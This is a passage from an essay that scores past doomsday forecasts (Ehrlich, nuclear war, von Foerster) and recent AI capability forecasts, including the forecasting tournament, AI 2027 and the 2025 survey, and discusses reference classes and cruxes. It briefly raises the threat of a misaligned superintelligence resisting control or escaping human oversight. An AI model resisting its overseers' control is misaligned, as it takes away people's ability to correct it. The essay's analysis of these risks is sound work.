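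Simon would have expected to lose several of these even if his view of the world was correct. Cropland per person, for example, tends to shrink whenever the population grows, whether or not anyone goes hungry. On the measures he preferred, he would have lost only on skin cancer. Life expectancy rose by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004, to 68.7, and had reached 72.6 by 2018. The food supply per person also rose.

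Bets about AI can have the same fault. An optimist and a pessimist could bet on test scores or chip sales, but they would learn little about the danger if both expected the numbers to rise. A substitute measure works only when the two sides would give clearly different odds on its outcome. They have to check this before they bet, because the loser can always argue afterwards that the measure was a poor one.

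### Ehrlich's response to failure

Interviewed for a New York Times documentary in 2015, Ehrlich said of his predictions that "timing to an ecologist is very very different" from timing to an average person. Caplan objected in Econlib that if this excuse were acceptable, nobody could ever be wrong, and one of his readers questioned whether it could cover a specific date such as "the year 2000".

Ehrlich did not soften his views either. *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)* (Null, 2015) quotes him as saying, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today." He argued that the planet is finite, but that was just as true in 1968 and doesn't indicate when a catastrophe would happen. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*, after criticism of a television interview in 2022 he tweeted, "If I'm always wrong so is science", arguing that other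 scientists had reviewed his work.

A forecaster cannot legitimately revise a flat prediction after it fails, because it gave no probability to what happened. Ehrlich would have had to drop the famine forecast and make a new one, with its own evidence and date. He may have had evidence for a new forecast, since by then he was warning about the mass extinction of other species, but that evidence could not support the one about famine.

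Stewart Brand, a former supporter, asked the New York Times "how many years do you have to not have the world end" before concluding that the reason for expecting it was wrong.

Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, aged 93, and the arguments about his record resumed. The New York Times described his predictions as "premature", and the Washington Examiner replied that most were wrong. "Wrong" is more accurate for the famine forecast at least, because a forecast is premature only if the event happens later. The geographer Danny Dorling, in his *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* in Nature, credits Ehrlich with alerting the public to possible environmental problems, but says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

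On November 18 the journal PNAS published a tribute to Paul Ehrlich that put his "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that a scientific journal should engage seriously with predictions that proved false. She also wrote that Ehrlich had suggested sterilizing all Indian men with three or more children, and that in 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized more than 8 million people, sometimes withholding ration cards from those who refused. Ehrlich did not run that campaign, and nobody can say how much smaller it would have been without his book. But it shows that acting on a false alarm can do great harm, so "better safe than sorry" is not enough reason to act on a warning.

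Demsas gives Ehrlich credit for being specific. Because he named a decade and a number of deaths, everyone can see that he was wrong.

### Nuclear war

Writers on nuclear war were often just as certain and usually less specific. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow was more specific than most, telling American scientists in 1960 that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off", which he called a certainty. The same year the American strategist Herman Kahn wrote that unless people thought more soberly about strategy, there would be a cataclysm before 2000, and maybe even before 1965.

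In 1979 Hans Morgenthau predicted that a third world war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. He gave no date, saying only that the international system was too unstable to survive "for long". Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that humanity would have to choose between annihilation and giving up nuclear weapons, and that it was "hard to believe that it will not be soon". He trusted that people would choose to disarm. More than forty years later, there has been no nuclear annihilation, and nuclear weapons still exist.

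| Prediction | Deadline | Stated chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions starve | End of the 1970s | Certain | 1 |
| Ehrlich, 1970: the planet can no longer support humanity | 1985 | Certain | 1 |
| Ehrlich: England no longer exists | 2000 | "Fair" odds | 0.25, if that means 50% |
| Snow, 1960: nuclear bombs go off | 1970 | Certain | 1 |
| Kahn, 1960: cataclysm without more sober thought | 2000 | Certain | None, as the condition is too vague |
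| Morgenthau, 1979: third world war | None | Certain | None |
| Schell, 1982: annihilation or disarmament | "Soon" | None | None |
| Allison, 2004: nuclear terrorist attack on America | 2014 | More than 50% | Above 0.25, if the condition held |

The last row comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that "on the current path" such an attack was more likely than not within a decade. Unlike most of the others, he gave something close to a probability, so the absence of an attack in that decade counts moderately against him. He could say that governments left the path he described, though he did not specify what would count as leaving it.

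The absence of nuclear war refuted Snow, but it is compatible with some probabilistic forecasts. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the yearly risk had been a constant 10%, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 3,300, so nobody should believe that figure. The chance would have been just under 10% at a yearly risk of 3%, and 46% at a yearly risk of 1%. Few of the famous warnings gave a yearly probability, but today's evidence would barely count against someone who warned throughout the Cold War of a 1% yearly risk, even though that risk implies roughly even odds of nuclear war over a lifetime.

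One more doomsday passed in November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* predicting that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Their descendants would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death". DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, retells the story. The prediction came from fitting a curve to past populations, in which t is the year:

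population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve did well for thirty years. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the real population was about 5.3 billion. Then birth rates fell. By 2010 the curve gave 10.9 billion, while the real population was about 7 billion, so its failure was obvious sixteen years before the predicted date. A good fit over three decades had not shown that the trend would continue.

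### From overpopulation to AI

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old scares about new things, compared Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). The article opens with Ehrlich's line about the end coming within 15 years. It argues that both men are fatalists with scientific-sounding arguments and too much reputation at stake to change their minds. It adds that evolution has made people see doom where there is none, and that frightened governments do damage, as the sterilizations in India showed. It ends with the question of what date must pass without doom before Yudkowsky admits he was wrong.

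The demand is sound, and Brand's question applies to Yudkowsky as well as it did to Ehrlich. Yudkowsky once came close to giving a date when he said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten age in about 2027 and 2028. Because he gave them a fair chance of surviving, their survival will count only moderately against him.

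The rest of the comparison is weaker. Ehrlich's error about farming is not evidence about whether an AI would pursue goals its makers did not intend. Pessimists Archive argues that chess is a poor model of the real world, because a program can practise chess against itself millions of times. That argument does bear on AI, but it doesn't depend on Ehrlich having been wrong. The newsletter also mocked the idea that a superhuman system was close. Three years later, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

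Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who takes AI risk seriously, attacks the argument that past false alarms are a reason to dismiss fears about AI in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering someone who had pointed out that people once feared coffee. One false alarm, he writes, shows only that false alarms exist, which everybody knew. He compares the argument to claiming that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish. He adds that rulers who feared coffee houses weren't even wrong, because people did organize revolutions in them.

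Alexander considers a more generous reading, in which the coffee story is meant to remind people of many other false alarms. He replies that people have also often worried too little, as with tobacco, leaded petrol, global warming and the opioid OxyContin. Anyone using either pattern as a rule would have to show that it is more common, and he doubts that anyone has. He applies the same standard to a story he had enjoyed from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander concludes that this story proves as little about superintelligence as the coffee story does.

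How strongly an example supports a prediction also depends on how someone found it. If a person looks only for reasons why Russia will win a war, their finding that Russia has good tanks is very weak evidence, because they would have found some reason even if Russia were likely to lose. The same finding from an impartial survey would be some evidence, though not much.

Alexander writes that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, and gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples, but he names nobody who predicted them. Tobacco and leaded petrol are mostly cases where the public ignored a danger. To judge a warning, a reader needs to know how many past warnings came true. A list of disasters doesn't show this, because many disasters could have arrived without much warning even if every prophet of doom had been wrong.

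Some predictions of catastrophe have come true. In 1887 Friedrich Engels wrote that the next European war would be a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill one another, followed by famine, disease and the collapse of monarchies. The First World War killed roughly that many soldiers and brought down four empires. Epidemiologists warned for years before Covid-19 that a new respiratory virus would cause a pandemic.

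In 2025 people worried about AI argued over a list of this kind. One side collected old warnings about social change that had turned out right. Ancient critics of writing, for example, feared that people would stop memorizing, and people largely did stop. Opponents replied with failed predictions, from the Rapture to the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism, and said that hand-picked examples from either side prove nothing without an unbiased sample. Others pointed out that the two sides were counting different things, and that a pessimist's success in predicting the decline of poetry recitals is no reason to trust another pessimist's prediction of the end of the world.

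### Fifty failures and the next prediction

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how often predictions of a given kind come true. With no successes in it, the obvious estimate is zero, which is too low, since a thing that has never happened may still happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a better one in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

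(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the possible rates, each weighted by that probability, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next prediction succeeds. After 50 failed predictions of catastrophe, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 1.9%.

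This holds only if the 50 predictions were similar, independent, and chosen without bias. The answer changes a lot under different assumptions, as can be seen with some hypothetical numbers.

| Assumption about the 50 failures | Chance that the next prediction comes true |
|---|---|
| 50 separate and similar predictions | 1.9% |
| 50 predictions that repeat only 5 different scares | 14% |
| 50 separate predictions, but the list left out 10 that came true | 18% |

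The second row matters for nuclear war because the absence of a third world war is one outcome, however many people expected such a war. The third row is about how people make lists. Books and articles about failed doomsayers collect failures and leave out accurate warnings, such as those from epidemiologists who were right. They usually also leave out warnings that people heeded, and a careless compiler could even list the ozone warnings, which were heeded, as a false alarm.

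A list of past extinction predictions can contain only failures, no matter how carefully someone compiles it. To learn how reliable alarming predictions are, it is better to study a kind that could include successes, such as predictions of at least a million deaths.

There is no agreed way to choose the class, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. A critic groups warnings about AI with those about overpopulation and the Rapture. A pessimist might prefer cases in which a more intelligent species met a less intelligent one, such as humans and the other apes, most of which fared badly. Someone else might pick warnings that specialists gave about their own technology. In 2008 a lawsuit claimed that the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but the physicists who understood the machine said it was safe. Some of the people building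 AI, by contrast, are raising the alarm themselves. Experts can still be wrong, however. Ehrlich won the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in his field, in the same year that he paid Simon.

Narrowing the reference class makes its cases more similar to AI but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only AI and has no completed trials, so Laplace's rule gives 50%, which reflects only ignorance.

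A reader who accepts the 1.9% as a starting point has odds of 1 to 51. To raise that to Hubinger's 10%, she would need evidence about 5.7 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, and to reach 95%, evidence nearly a thousand times as likely. The evidence also has to be better than what earlier prophets offered, because they too had arguments, and von Foerster had an equation that fitted the data. A serious case about AI might justify 10%, but 95% is far harder to justify, so the history of failure makes the most difference to people who are nearly certain.

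### What the failures do support

The record gives good reason to distrust short dates. Ehrlich allowed two to fifteen years and Snow allowed ten, and they were wrong, while Engels and the epidemiologists described a danger without saying when it would arrive. It is easier to see that something could go wrong than to say when. But the comparison favors undated warnings, because they can never be proved wrong. Engels's war began 27 years after he described it, and a critic could have called him a false prophet for most of that time. The comparison still supports taking the dates less seriously than the dangers, so Lifland's "3-12 months" deserves more doubt than his general fear of losing control, though he said only that it might happen in that time.

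The record also counts against flat certainty, especially when the forecaster rules out in advance that anyone could respond. Ehrlich dismissed crash programs, and von Foerster's curve did not allow for couples deciding to have fewer children. In both cases people changed what they did. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI may likewise underestimate how companies and governments will react to early problems. But a misaligned superintelligence might resist attempts to control it, an obstacle with no parallel in the older cases. Whether people could still adapt depends on how much warning they get, and we can't determine that from past failed predictions.

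Failed predictions are much weaker evidence against a forecast of 10% than against a confident one. If fifty forecasters had each given a 10% chance to a separate catastrophe and none had happened, the odds against that result would be almost 200 to 1 if their forecasts were right, and readers could conclude that people who say 10% exaggerate. No such record exists, because most of the prophets whom critics quote gave no numbers. Kennedy's odds for the Cuban Missile Crisis are a rare exception, and they concern a single event.

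A forecaster who never says what would show that she was wrong deserves less trust, and Ehrlich's case shows that giving a date is not enough. He kept his belief after his dates for the famines passed, and he had never said beforehand which beliefs he would give up if the famines failed to come. An AI forecaster could answer Brand's question now, for instance by saying that she will halve her estimate of the danger if AI systems do nearly all AI research for three years and nobody loses control of them.

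## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

AI forecasters have their own record, so there is no need to judge them by Ehrlich's. Almost all of it consists of forecasts of AI capabilities. For about sixty years, these were mostly wrong or too vague to score. In recent years, forecasters have given numerical answers to many questions with set dates, and their most common mistake on tests of AI ability has been to underestimate how well AI would do.

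### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when a machine would match human thinking, the oldest from the 1950s, and assigned each a median date. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those of older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted a date 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect such a machine to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

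Forecasters can honestly keep predicting human-level AI in "twenty years" if its yearly chance is steady. With a median wait of twenty years, the chance of going sixty years without it is one in eight, which is unlikely but not enough to discredit the forecast. Few of the forecasters gave odds, though, so nobody can tell whether they meant a steady yearly chance.

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the same history for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this usually omit his next point, that humans would keep an advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face dealings with customers. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another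 founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists predicted when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group, which is rarely quoted, was right, since no such machine existed by the end of 2022.

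Some early forecasts of AI really were too optimistic. I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed the log score, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Three years later he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. No one did, so that forecast gets a log score worse than 0.69 under his own rule. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years.

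The forecasts in such collections are also less independent than they look. About 70% of those Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Forecasting improved when forecasters had better questions to answer. AI researchers now publish benchmarks, standard tests for comparing systems, so a forecaster can predict next year's score instead of the arrival of a thinking machine. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt began collecting such forecasts in 2021. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), real scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell in "the far right tail" of what people had expected. Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments,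 underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers did better the following year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser degree, economic indicators, according to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

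The largest test so far began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for four months to forecast threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

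| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. If each group's olympiad figure is treated as one person's forecast, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of 3.77, and the experts have 0.84 and 2.45. The difference in log scores corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour.

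The same few companies improved the same kind of model, and one surge in ability probably explains most of the results in the four rows. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence only if the rows were independent tests. The fair ratio is nearer the two to four that each row gives alone.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their accuracy on AI may come partly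 from a general tendency to expect a lot from technology.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores are spread), which is within the range of chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a person at about the 3rd percentile.

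Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to catastrophe. A rule that assumes nothing will change scores perfectly in every year without a catastrophe, but it would also have given the olympiad gold no chance.

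### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-range risk forecasts to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The data can rule out a strong link but not a weak one, because if all 169 people count, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15. A score based on 38 questions, some of them about hydrogen prices, is also a noisy measure of how well somebody understands AI. For now, though, neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This matters particularly to sceptics, because the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk are sometimes presented as the verdict of people who are good at forecasting.

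Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts nine to one on the speed of AI progress, but it will provide little evidence about AI's danger.

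### Marking *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled their scenario with figures that anyone could check later. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the 2025 figures by converting each one into a pace, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. Valuations in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. Growth that took two or three months in the scenario took six in reality, so the pace was between a third and a half.

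Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February 2026 that the quantities in the scenario were, taken together, moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on their choice to group the predictions into categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two methods give different results when the more accurate predictions are concentrated in a few categories. Suppose one category holds four predictions, all at a pace of 0.9, and another holds a single prediction at 0.2. The mean of the five predictions is 0.76, and the mean of the two categories is 0.55. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the category figure is the better guide. It stops a topic from dominating merely because the scenario contained many numbers about it, but it also gives a doubtful number great weight when that number is the only one in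 its category.

The choice matters because the pace implies a date. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If the pace holds, dividing those months by it gives the new dates.

| Pace | All coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
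| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than those in the 65% row, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. In July they revised the 65% to about 75% after more data came in, and in November they moved their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario may also have been wrong about the size of training runs, since Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done one much larger than a run from February 2025. OpenAI's revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 instead of $18 billion. In a discussion on the website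 Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that an 80% mark for company finances was the average of the revenue result and the slower-than-predicted growth in valuation.

Coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers, got the lowest mark. The forecasters had set their estimate for early 2025 too high, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. After they lowered that starting point, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project suggests that this arguably marks the scenario "unfairly harshly", since uplift did grow during the year. But a wrong starting point is still an error, and the mark would be unfair only if it were meant to measure growth alone.

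The score for time horizons depends on whether one grades the forecasters' model or the curve they published. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, progress ran at 1.04 times the model's pace but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast and 1.04 for the model behind it.

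Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises the more basic objection that the test is too easy. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well AI handles the work their staff give it. At 80% success, the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messy. Naam also argues that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

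His critics reply that real work includes tasks nobody could complete, and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. The scenario can be nearly on time in forecasting results on METR's test and still be far too fast in forecasting what AI does in an office. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this difficulty. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on uplift and revenue, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs before a company could do without its programmers.

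### The 2025 survey

A scenario written by five people could owe its score to luck. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. The respondents came mostly through the newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of causing something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their views were therefore close to those of the people whose catastrophe forecasts are now in the news.

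| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
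| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly good, with one large underestimate and one modest overestimate. The biggest surprise was revenue, which forecasters put too low. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but a forecaster who started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion. People unusually excited about AI underestimated how fast customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry.

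Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of these ranges contained it, so people were slightly too cautious. For Cybench, 70% contained it. For revenue, only 58% contained it, which is poor calibration.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for hacking would rise and a 65% chance for the ability to act independently, and both rose. The median was 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where many respondents doubted that a model could give a novice real help, but that level rose too. These questions come closer to the danger itself than any others that have been scored, but they concern what a model could help someone do, and OpenAI decided the answers.

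Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could easily produce the difference (p = 0.39). One reason the groups did similarly is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs.

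### Who underestimated, and who overestimated

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored his own forecasts of AI progress alongside other people's. He had joined a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was.

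His own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by December 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

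Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of those the month before, although nobody had yet formally validated the result. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such progress. Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

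Todd blames two errors for his forecasts being too slow. He forecast a rate of progress between an old trend and a faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts, so his results should be treated with some caution. But he included several misses, and the tournament's results point the same way. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment.

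Company leaders were the main exception. Todd judged that they were slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, counting only one of five settled forecasts, the olympiad gold, as a success. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that radiologists would become obsolete also failed. The site collects the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and five is a small number. It also gives no credit for an event that comes a year late, whereas Todd's rule allows for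 that delay.

The loudest sceptics have fared no better. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the record of a prominent critic of the industry, who in November 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% the next year and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu does not favour the optimists either, having found in 2022 that famous futurists were generally wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to mark, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

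People who expected rapid AI progress have a better record since 2021 than people who expected slow progress. The most extreme dates, such as Musk's, were wrong, and the *AI 2027* scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate than most experts' forecasts.

### From capability to catastrophe

These scores are evidence about only one part of a catastrophe forecast, the chance that a dangerous system arrives by the forecast's deadline. Suppose a sceptic in 2022 gave such a system a 2% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, for a total of 0.1%. If the benchmark results persuade her to raise the 2% to 40%, her total must rise to 2%, even though she has learned nothing new about how dangerous the system would be. A sceptic who always expected fast progress but thinks powerful AI is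 nearly harmless has no reason to revise the forecast.

So the recent record weakens reassurances that relied on AI being decades away. This matters more for the autumn 2026 forecasts, which cover one to ten years, than it did for the tournament's questions about 2100, by which time even slow progress might have produced a dangerous system. The record does not help decide whether such a system would escape control, because people who feared AI and people who did not gave the olympiad gold the same probability.

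A good forecasting record in one subject does not transfer well even to neighbouring subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026. Most of its technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Kokotajlo had expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and he has since said that he was probably wrong about AI shifting people's political views. *AI 2027* likewise had China merging its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

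Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend the trend in test scores but have no such trend for what a government will do. Whether a dangerous system leads to a catastrophe depends partly on how companies and governments respond to it. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out the political question of whether one will happen. Its forecasters have a weaker record on questions of that kind.

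## Evidence that can count before the date arrives

To judge forecasts of AI catastrophe before their dates arrive, readers need earlier events that should make those forecasts more or less believable. Forecasters call a question about such an event a crux if its answer would change somebody's mind. A good record of predicting AI capabilities cannot settle whether a very capable system would escape human control.

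### The search for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute paired people worried about AI with sceptics and asked them to look for cruxes together. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped choose the eleven worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers.

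Two groups, one sceptical and one worried about AI risk, forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. Each side could summarize the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

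The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into a few dozen questions, nearly all due to be resolved by 2030. For each, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the risk by 2100 if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the matching risk estimate for a no.

They then measured how much each answer was worth. Suppose a participant puts the risk at u and the chance of a yes at c. She would put the risk at u₁ after a yes and u₀ after a no. The value of information is

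c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

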